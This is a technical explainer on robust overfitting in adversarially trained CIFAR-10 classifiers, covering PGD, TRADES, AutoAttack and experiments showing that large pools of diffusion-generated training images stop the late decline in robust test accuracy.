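# Diffusion-generated data as a remedy for robust overfitting

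## What is robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting occurs in image classifiers trained to withstand deliberate tampering with their input. Such a classifier learns from images that an attack has already altered. At first, its accuracy on altered images rises for both the training set and new images. After a point, accuracy on the altered training images continues to rise while accuracy on new altered images declines. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measured it on four datasets.

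Ordinary classifiers rarely get worse with longer training. A modern network can fit its training images perfectly and still improve on new ones, so researchers usually train for as long as possible. With robust classifiers, which are trained to resist attacks, training that long lowers accuracy on new images under attack. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Another is to add a very large number of images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that adding these images eliminates robust overfitting.

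### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical case, in which the network classifies the original photograph correctly but gets the altered copy wrong, although a person cannot see the difference.

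"Small" needs a definition. Write $x$ for the image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, a list of changes $\delta_i$ to the numbers that make up the image. The most common rule limits the largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. Under the usual bound, $\epsilon = 8/255$, an attack may move each number up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The main alternative limits the perturbation's overall length, or $\ell_2$ norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, usually to 128/255. On a small image, that allows about 2.3 levels per number if the attack spreads the change evenly, or much more in a few places.

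The small images mostly come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Classifiers train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the other 10,000. The dataset is small enough by current standards that a laboratory can train for the hundreds or thousands of epochs (passes through the training set) needed to study overfitting.

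### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, the standard defence, is easy to state. Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $\ell$ small, where the loss measures how badly the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ misses the correct label $y$. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

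The inner maximization selects the most damaging permitted perturbation of each image, and the outer minimization selects the weights that minimize the resulting loss. If the inner loss were small for every permitted $\delta$, no attack within the bound could succeed.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation within the bound and repeats one update:

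$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \ell$ shows which way to change each number in the image to raise the loss. The attack keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every number by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and clips any change that exceeds the bound. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of size 2/255. Four steps in a constant direction are enough to go from the original image to the edge of the permitted region, and the rest can correct the perturbation. Training against an $N$-step attack is typically about $N$ times slower than ordinary training (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*).

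To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same every time, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 46%, which is the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack.

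### The TRADES loss

Many of the later experiments replace this objective with one called TRADES. It comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error counts the images that the network gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error counts those it gets right, but which lie so close to the line between two classes that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each. In its usual form, which *SORA* (2026) writes out, it is

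$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and equals zero when they match. The second term therefore penalizes the network for changing its prediction under attack, whatever that prediction was. This term does not use the label $y$, so, as Zhang and colleagues noted, it suits images without reliable labels.

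The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most CIFAR-10 work uses a $\beta$ of 5 or 6. With $\beta = 6$ and a larger network, they reported 56.6% robust accuracy, which looked like a big improvement over the 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under a similar 20-step attack.

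### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

A weak attack makes a classifier's robust accuracy look higher than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons PGD can be weak. First, its step size is fixed, so it can fail to reach the worst perturbation. Second, when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to move in, even if a damaging perturbation exists nearby.

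Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls; one uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network scales up its outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten points for 13 of them. TRADES lost relatively little, dropping from a reported 56.4% to 53.1%.

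AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch, so learning curves usually show robust accuracy under plain PGD. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses a 40-step version, PGD-40, for its curves and stronger attacks for its final results. Accuracies under PGD tend to be a few points higher than under AutoAttack, so a value read off a curve is not directly comparable to an AutoAttack result.

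### The 2020 discovery

Rice and colleagues first repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment, tracking performance on the test set throughout training. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

Shortly after the first of those cuts, robust test error dropped sharply to 43.2%, its lowest value. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. This rise wiped out a large part of what adversarial training had gained. Meanwhile, error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

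The same thing happened on every dataset tested, under both norms. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and ImageNet contains much larger photographs in a thousand classes. The figures are robust test error in percent.

| Dataset | Norm | Bound | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
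| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | see below | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows show the largest rises in robust error but deserve the least weight. Rice and colleagues continued training released models for these runs instead of starting from scratch. The results varied greatly from epoch to epoch, and error on clean images also rose steeply (from 37.0% to 50.5% in the $\ell_\infty$ run), so the decline was not limited to robustness. They also give three different bounds for the $\ell_2$ run (76/255, 128/255 and 3). The rises of 1 to 8 points on the three smaller datasets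 are a better guide to the size of robust overfitting.

The timing of the decline also varies. On SVHN, where training started with a lower learning rate, the decline began before any cut to that rate, so the cut cannot be a necessary trigger. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_\infty$ perturbation bounds from 2/255 to 8/255 and found the overfitting much milder with the smaller bounds.

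TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code for a full 200-epoch schedule, robust test error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 50.6% at the last. Their results table, which uses a slightly stronger attack, lists 45.0% for the best checkpoint, which makes the rise 5.6 points. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) also found that TRADES overfits, though less than plain PGD training.

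Much of the apparent progress since 2017 therefore came from the choice of when to stop training. The schedule in the TRADES paper first cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 of 100, and the released code stops at epoch 76, almost exactly where robustness peaks. When Rice and colleagues gave plain PGD training the same advantage by keeping its best checkpoint, it reached 42.3% robust error under the same 20-step attack, slightly better than the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The two methods are also nearly level under AutoAttack, with 53.4% robust accuracy for early-stopped PGD training and 53.1% for TRADES, though the networks are not identical.

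### Why early stopping won

Rice and colleagues then tested the standard remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, a ResNet-18. They compared these remedies with early stopping, for which they set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust error on them, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. That checkpoint had 46.9% robust test error, only slightly worse than the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in the whole run, which can only be identified by using the test set.

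None of the usual remedies for overfitting matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, finished at 48.8% robust test error. Mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, finished at 49.1%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights ($\ell_1$ regularization) gave 53.0%. For a penalty on their squares ($\ell_2$), Rice and colleagues report 55.2% in one table and 51.4% in another, both clearly worse than early stopping. Combining these remedies with early stopping hardly helped. The best checkpoints of cutout, mixup and the $\ell_2$ penalty were all within half a point of 46.7%. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs from outside CIFAR-10 improved on early stopping.

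Stronger penalties could eliminate the overfitting, but only by constraining the network so much that it could not fit even its training images well. The training and test curves then coincided and the late decline disappeared, but the final robust error was worse than that of an overfitting network whose training was stopped early.

Gentler learning-rate schedules did not help either. Rice and colleagues replaced the sudden cut with a linear decline, a cosine curve, a rise and fall, and a staircase spread over 500 epochs. All of these led to overfitting in the end, and all gave a worse best checkpoint than the original schedule. Larger networks did better throughout but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 lowered the best error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, a rise of 7 points from best to final.

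In one of their side experiments, a model trained for only 50 epochs with a low-compute, single-step attack and a learning rate that rose and then fell showed no robust overfitting, and its best result came at the end of training. With more epochs, the overfitting returned. So if any later proposed cure shows no decline in robust performance, its training run may simply have been too short.

Early stopping is a workaround with its own problems. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* warns that the test curve of PGD training is very steep around its best point, so stopping slightly too soon or too late could hurt performance a lot, especially when data are scarce. Early stopping also ends training while clean accuracy is still improving, and the network loses whatever else it might have learned from a longer run. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting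 as a central failure mode of adversarial training, which early stopping only partly relieves.

### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject report two different numbers, sometimes under one name. The best-to-last drop compares two moments on the same test set:

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{test}}(\text{best checkpoint}) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{last checkpoint})$$

where $A$ is robust accuracy. The robust generalization gap compares two sets of images at the same moment:

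$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{train}}(\text{checkpoint}) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{checkpoint})$$

Either can be zero while the other is large. Take two invented runs, each with one checkpoint halfway through and one at the end:

| | Training images, halfway → end | Test images, halfway → end | Drop | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 70% → 85% | 58% → 60% | 0 | 25 points |
| Run B | 58% → 52% | 58% → 52% | 6 points | 0 |

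Run A has no robust overfitting because its test accuracy never fell, even though the network does far better on training images than on new ones and more training widened the gap. Run B loses six points of accuracy on both the test set and the training images, so it has a different problem. Wong and colleagues describe an extreme case of this kind, "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against a single-step attack abruptly loses nearly all its accuracy under a multi-step attack, even on its own training images.

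Robust overfitting therefore requires the test curve to fall while the training curve rises, and the best-to-last drop measures the resulting damage. Papers use the word "gap" for different quantities. *MEAT* (2024) uses it for the best-to-last drop (2.3 points for TRADES in its experiments), Wei and colleagues for the difference in performance between training and test images, and Wang and colleagues for a generalization gap between clean and robust accuracy. *Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes poor robust generalization, which means low training error alongside high test error, from robust overfitting, which means that test performance deteriorates as training continues. A remedy can stop that deterioration and still leave a large difference between training and test error.

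### What a diffusion model does

The outside photographs that helped Rice and colleagues are not always available, but images from a diffusion model can substitute for them. A diffusion model is a neural network that makes new images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, at every strength from faint grain to complete static, and adjusts the network until it can estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the program starts with pure static and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The aim is a picture that resembles the training images without copying any particular one. A class-conditional model also receives a class name, such as "frog", and produces an image to match. The model that Wang and colleagues used needs about 20 of these noise-removal steps per image. For CIFAR-10, it was trained only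 on the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, and it can generate millions of new images from them.

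## How are generated images added to adversarial training?

The procedure for adding generated images comes from earlier work with real photographs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They labelled the pictures with a classifier, then trained a robust network on them and CIFAR-10 together.

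Researchers at DeepMind then replaced the photographs with generated images, first in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and then, with a fuller account of the method, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). Later researchers changed the generator and the amounts of data, but they still train a generator, sample images from it, label them, and mix them with the real ones.

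### Training the generator and sampling images

The generator normally trains only on the classifier's training set. Otherwise, any gain in robustness might come from the extra photographs the generator had learned from. Rebuffi and colleagues downloaded a pretrained diffusion model, so they asked its makers to confirm that it had trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

One experiment shows why this matters. Wang and colleagues tested two generators on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes taken from ImageNet. Robust accuracy was 23.4% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone and 31.3% with one trained on all of ImageNet. (The two runs also mixed real and generated images in different proportions, so the generator may not explain the whole difference.)

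In practice, researchers generate a fixed pool of images before training and save it, because this is more efficient than generating new images throughout training. Wang and colleagues needed about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs to generate 5 million images. Training a WRN-28-10 on the same hardware took 3.45 minutes per epoch, or 23 hours for 400 epochs. Since the pool is finite, the network can train on the same generated image many times.

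### Labelling the images

Some generators produce images without class labels. A separate classifier then gives each image a pseudo-label, which is the class it assigns the highest probability. This classifier is a non-robust network because it labels only unperturbed images, and non-robust networks are more accurate on those. The classifiers used for labelling in these CIFAR-10 experiments are correct on about 96% of test images.

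The remaining errors in the pseudo-labels seem to reduce robust accuracy only slightly. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, where they had 531,000 extra images with true labels. Robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so nearly all of the gain came from the images themselves.

Generated images can improve robust accuracy even when a poor classifier labels them. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on 1 million diffusion images labelled by classifiers of varying quality. With a labeller that was only 74% accurate, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% without generated data and 60.7% with their usual labeller. The TRADES loss may partly explain this tolerance of labelling errors, since a wrong pseudo-label affects only its term for clean accuracy.

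A class-conditional generator makes the labeller unnecessary. Wang and colleagues generated the same number of images for each class and labelled each image with the class used to generate it.

### Keeping the top-scoring fifth

Some generated images are ambiguous or do not match their label. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million CIFAR-10 images, 500,000 per class, and scored each one with an ordinary classifier to filter out the worst. They kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class, 1 million in total.

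They did not filter their larger pools, so their 1-million and 5-million image pools differ both in size and in how the images were chosen.

The highest-scoring images may not be the best ones to keep. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) argue for keeping images close to the boundary between classes, where a small perturbation can change the prediction. They pass each image through the labeller and cluster the values from the layer just before the output. Their best method favours images almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres, but includes some ordinary images so that the network does not overfit to the boundary. With this selection, they obtained nearly the same robust accuracy from five to ten times less extra data.

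### The mixed objective

Gowal and colleagues combine the two sources of images in one objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{real}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big] + (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{generated}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial training loss on real images. The second is the same loss on generated images, with the pseudo-label $g(x)$ in place of the true label. The mixing factor $\alpha$ weights the two terms, from training on generated images alone at $\alpha = 0$ to ordinary adversarial training at $\alpha = 1$. The formula uses the plain adversarial loss, but the experiments use TRADES for both kinds of image.

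The training program draws a fraction $\alpha$ of every batch from the real images and the rest from the generated pool. This fraction is called the original-to-generated ratio, but it is a share of the whole batch, so a ratio of 0.3 means 3 real images for every 7 generated ones. The program attacks all the images in the batch in the same way, then updates the weights once.

Each real image still counts for more than each generated one, because there are far fewer real images. With $n$ real and $N$ generated images, the weight of one generated image relative to one real image is

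$$w = \frac{(1-\alpha)/N}{\alpha/n}$$

Carmon and colleagues filled half of each batch with their 500,000 extra photographs, which gives $w = 0.1$. With 1 million generated images and a ratio of 0.3, $w$ is about 0.12.

The best share of real images in each training batch depends on the quality of the generated images. A higher share keeps training closer to the real data but leaves less room for new images. When Gowal and colleagues used extremely blurry images, sampled from a simple statistical fit to each class, batches with 80% real images worked best. With good diffusion images, the best share is much lower.

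Wang and colleagues found 0.3 best for a pool of 1 million images and preferred 0.2 for larger pools. The evidence for preferring 0.2 is weak. In three comparisons with 5 million images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.05 to 0.20 points higher with 0.2 than with 0.3, while repeated runs of a single setting varied by about 0.12 points.

### What counts as an epoch

Adding 1 million generated images to CIFAR-10 would make one pass through the training data 21 times as long, so comparisons by epoch would mean little. These papers therefore use a CIFAR-10-equivalent epoch, which is 50,000 training images processed, regardless of the size of the pool. If the ratio of real images to all images is 0.3, each epoch uses 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones.

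This definition keeps the amount of computation per epoch constant, since that depends mainly on how many images the program attacks. The number of weight updates per epoch still varies with batch size. For example, Wang and colleagues ran 400 epochs with batches of 512, or about 39,000 updates. Their longest run was 2,400 epochs with batches of 2,048, or about 59,000 updates. The longer run processed six times as many images but made only 1.5 times as many updates.

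### How often the network sees each image

The settings above determine how many times, on average, the network sees each image during training. For a ratio $\alpha$, $E$ epochs and a pool of $N$ generated images:

$$\text{views per generated image} = \frac{(1-\alpha) \times 50{,}000 \times E}{N} \qquad\quad \text{views per real image} = \alpha \times E$$

The counts in the next table are calculations from the published settings, not figures that the papers report.

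| Run | Generated pool | Epochs | Ratio | Views per generated image | Views per real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | none | 400 | 1 | – | 400 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50K | 400 | 0.3 | 280 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100K | 400 | 0.3 | 140 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | 200K | 400 | 0.3 | 70 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | 500K | 400 | 0.3 | 28 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1M | 400 | 0.3 | 14 | 120 |
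| Wang and colleagues | 5M | 400 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20M | 400 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50M | 400 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 120 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1M | 800 | 0.3 | 28 | 240 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20M | 2,400 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 480 |

Wang and colleagues give two ratios for pools above 1 million images, 0.2 in their general set-up and 0.3 for the experiments on pool size. The table uses 0.3 for the 400-epoch runs because their 5-million result matches the one they list elsewhere for that ratio. A ratio of 0.2 would change the views per generated image only slightly, from 2.8 to 3.2 in the 5-million pool, but would lower the views per real image from 120 to 80. Wang and colleagues also set aside 1,024 real images to choose the best checkpoint, which raises the views of the remaining real images by about 2%.

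Each time training uses an image, the program shifts and flips it at random, then computes a new perturbation against the current network. But 280 variations of one image still contain much less new information than 280 different images.

A 400-epoch run at a ratio of 0.3 draws only 14 million times from the generated pool, so it never uses most of a 50-million-image pool. Wang and colleagues also drew images with replacement, so the same image could come up more than once. On average, a run would then use about 12 million different images from the 50-million pool and 10 million from the 20-million pool. Similar results from these two pools would therefore be weak evidence about the value of another 30 million images.

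The largest run so far in this line of work is reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its best network trained on 500 million samples, equivalent to 10,000 epochs. The generated images came from three pools of 100 million, each made by a different generator, and every batch held 1 real image for every 7 generated ones. If the 500 million includes the real images, as the paper suggests, the network trained on each generated image about 1.5 times and each real image about 1,250 times.

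### Fewer repeats of the real images

Adding generated images without changing the number of epochs gives the network new images and also reduces how often it sees each real one, from 400 times to 120 in the 400-epoch runs. If robust overfitting comes from repeating real images too often, reducing the repetition could delay it even without the new images. Simply comparing training with and without generated data cannot separate the two effects.

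Comparing pools of different sizes avoids this problem. Each real image gets 120 views whether the pool holds 50,000 generated images or 50 million, so differences between those runs must come from the generated images. However, the total number of draws from the pool is fixed at 14 million, so a larger pool also means fewer views of each generated image. These runs therefore cannot separate the effect of more variety from the effect of less repetition.

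At a ratio of 0.2, a run of 2,000 epochs uses each real image 400 times, as often as 400 epochs without generated data. Wang and colleagues ran both and found almost no late decline in the run with generated images. Using the real images fewer times therefore cannot fully explain the difference, although the longer run also spread those uses over five times as many updates.

The original experiment with photographs supports the same conclusion. Carmon and colleagues doubled the batch size from 128 to 256 when they added the extra photographs, so each batch still held 128 CIFAR-10 images. Over 39,000 updates, the network saw each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times, as in a standard 100-epoch run. Robust accuracy did not fall late in training, though it did fall under two different sets of training settings when they left out the extra photographs. They tracked it on only 500 test images, enough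 to show a large decline but not a small one.

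## How much generated data stops the fall in test robustness?

On CIFAR-10, with a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, test robustness stops falling once the generated set reaches somewhere between 200,000 and 500,000 images, four to ten times the size of the real training set. This estimate comes from one experiment by Wang and colleagues, who varied the number of generated images and kept almost everything else fixed. Earlier work had shown only that half a million extra photographs, or a million generated images, could be enough.

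### The precedent with real photographs

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on batches of 128 images, half from CIFAR-10 and half from the 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues had collected. At its best checkpoint, the network had a robust test error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the photographs. But over the last five epochs the error averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which is no better than stopping early without any extra data.

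Rice and colleagues attribute a 6.9-point rise in test error mainly to noise rather than robust overfitting. Even after the training error had levelled off, the test error fluctuated within a range of almost 10 points, while the smoothed curve stayed fairly flat. In a run that noisy, the best checkpoint's score is partly due to chance, so a large drop from the best checkpoint to the last does not prove that robustness declined. The full curve is needed to tell whether it did.

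Rebuffi and colleagues got a much clearer result with 500,000 photographs of the same kind. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through. Robust test accuracy began to fall shortly after the cut when they trained without the photographs, but adding the photographs eliminated the fall completely. They did not use weight averaging in this comparison, so it cannot explain the difference.

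It is unclear why one group saw large swings and the other a stable curve. The experiments differed in network, loss, batch size and the share of extra images in each batch, and neither paper isolates their effects.

Rebuffi and colleagues then replaced the photographs with 1 million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. Robust accuracy again held steady after the learning-rate cut, but it still fell with images from two other kinds of generator. Against AutoAttack combined with one other attack, robust accuracy was 54.4% with no extra images, 60.7% with the diffusion images and 63.1% with the photographs. These experiments showed that both amounts were enough to prevent the fall, but not whether a smaller amount would be.

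### From 50,000 to 50 million images

To test how the amount of generated data affects the fall in test robustness, Wang and colleagues compared ten runs, one without generated data and nine with pools of increasing size. In each run, they trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, using a batch size of 512 and perturbations of up to 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.2 and decreased smoothly on a cosine schedule. All the runs used weight averaging and label smoothing, including the one without generated data.

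In the table below, the best PGD-40 figure is the highest test accuracy at any point in the run. AutoAttack is too slow to run throughout training, so its "best" figure comes from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on held-out images. The "best epoch" column gives the epoch of that checkpoint. Accuracies are in percent and drops are in percentage points. A negative drop means the last checkpoint did better than the "best" one.

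| Generated images | Best epoch | PGD-40 best | PGD-40 last | Drop | AutoAttack best | AutoAttack last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 | 9.19 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50K | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 6.94 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100K | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 4.90 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200K | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 1.37 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500K | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 0.16 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
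| 1M | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 | 0.17 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5M | 395 | 64.88 | 64.88 | 0.00 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 10M | 396 | 65.03 | 64.96 | 0.07 | 64.19 | 64.28 | −0.09 |
| 20M | 399 | 65.21 | 65.13 | 0.08 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
| 50M | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 | 0.12 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

Without generated data, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy even with weight averaging and label smoothing. Clean accuracy also fell, from 84.6% to 82.6%, whereas it rose slightly in the original experiment by Rice and colleagues.

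Adding 50,000 generated images, the same number as the real ones, removed only about a quarter of the drop in test robustness. The drop was still nearly 5 points with 100,000 generated images and about 1 point with 200,000. With 500,000 or more, the drop under PGD-40 never exceeded 0.17 points.

Those last small drops are not evidence of any decline. The best PGD-40 figure is the maximum over the whole run, so the drop cannot be negative, and a flat curve with a little noise would produce a small positive one. The AutoAttack figures do not have this bias, because the checkpoint was chosen without using the test images. Among the six pools of 500,000 images or more, the last checkpoint scored higher under AutoAttack than the selected one in three runs, the same in one and lower in two.

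More generated data also delays the best checkpoint, from epoch 91 with none to epoch 365 with 200,000 images. This makes the 200,000-image run harder to interpret, because robustness had only 35 epochs left to fall. With 500,000 images or more, the best epoch is so close to the end, when the learning rate is tiny, that the best and last networks are practically the same. The experiment therefore shows how much data a 400-epoch run needs, and a longer run could need more.

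Generated images also raise peak robust accuracy. PGD-40 accuracy at the last checkpoint was 17.2 points higher with 500,000 generated images than with none. Removing the late fall accounts for 9.0 of those points, and a higher best checkpoint accounts for the other 8.2. Someone who always stops early would still gain those 8.2 points.

### Training accuracy goes down while test accuracy goes up

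The robust generalization gap between training and test images also shrinks. Without generated data, the training loss approaches zero in the last few epochs, which suggests that the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly under attack. Wang and colleagues describe the gap at the last epoch as nearly 60%, but their own table lists a test accuracy of 46.5% at that point. Even perfect accuracy on the training images would leave a gap of only 53.5 points, so the true value is probably around 50.

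As the pool of generated images grows, robust accuracy falls on the training images and rises on the test images, so the gap between them closes. The strong weight penalties that Rice and colleagues tried also closed the gap, but they made the network worse on both sets.

Wang and colleagues found that adding generated images beyond 500,000 did not narrow the gap further. With that many or more, the network still does better on training images than on test images, but its test accuracy no longer falls.

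Wang and colleagues suggest that training accuracy is lower because some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly, and that the network benefits from practising on them. Alternatively, the network may have less chance to memorize because it sees each image in a larger pool fewer times. Training accuracy could then fall even if the images in the larger pool were no harder.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the generated images are unusually hard. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on DDPM images alone and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and 10,000 held-out generated images. With a pool of 1 million training images, they report a generalization gap of 5.7 points, meaning that the network did better on the generated images. Those networks had never seen a real photograph, so some advantage on generated images is to be expected. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for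 Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also cites an earlier observation that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. A mostly easy pool can still contain some difficult images, but the smaller number of repeats seems the more natural explanation for the fall in training accuracy.

The 5.7-point figure comes from comparing two test sets, neither of which was part of the training data. It therefore reflects how much generated images differ from real ones, and is weak evidence of how much the network has memorized. It can be confused with the robust generalization gap because Wang and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that more generated images shrink that gap.

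### Why the gains flatten

Adding more images beyond 500,000 helps only a little. Wang and colleagues' best AutoAttack result rose from 62.8% with 500,000 images to 64.5% with 50 million, a small gain for a hundred times as much data. They describe this as no significant improvement, which is a little strong because the gain is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. They attribute the lack of improvement to the network, which they consider too small to use all the data.

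Part of the explanation is that a 400-epoch run, with its 14 million draws, leaves much of the largest pools unused. For a pool of $N$ million images, the expected number of different images it uses, in millions, is

$$N\left(1 - e^{-14/N}\right)$$

The next table applies this formula to the larger pools.

| Pool | Different images used | Share of the pool | Best AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
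| 500K | 0.5M | 100% | 62.76% |
| 1M | 1.0M | 100% | 63.35% |
| 5M | 4.7M | 94% | 64.05% |
| 10M | 7.5M | 75% | 64.19% |
| 20M | 10.1M | 50% | 64.27% |
| 50M | 12.2M | 24% | 64.53% |

Going from 10 million to 50 million images thus gives the network only about 60% more variety, so it is not surprising that accuracy hardly changes. But undrawn images cannot explain the whole plateau. Between 50,000 and 500,000 images, each doubling of the pool added about 2.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy. Beyond 500,000, each doubling of the number of images *actually used* added only about 0.4 points. The slowdown is already visible between 500,000 and 5 million, where the network sees almost every image in the pool. (The step from 1 million to 5 million is not a pure test of size, because only the smaller pool is filtered.)

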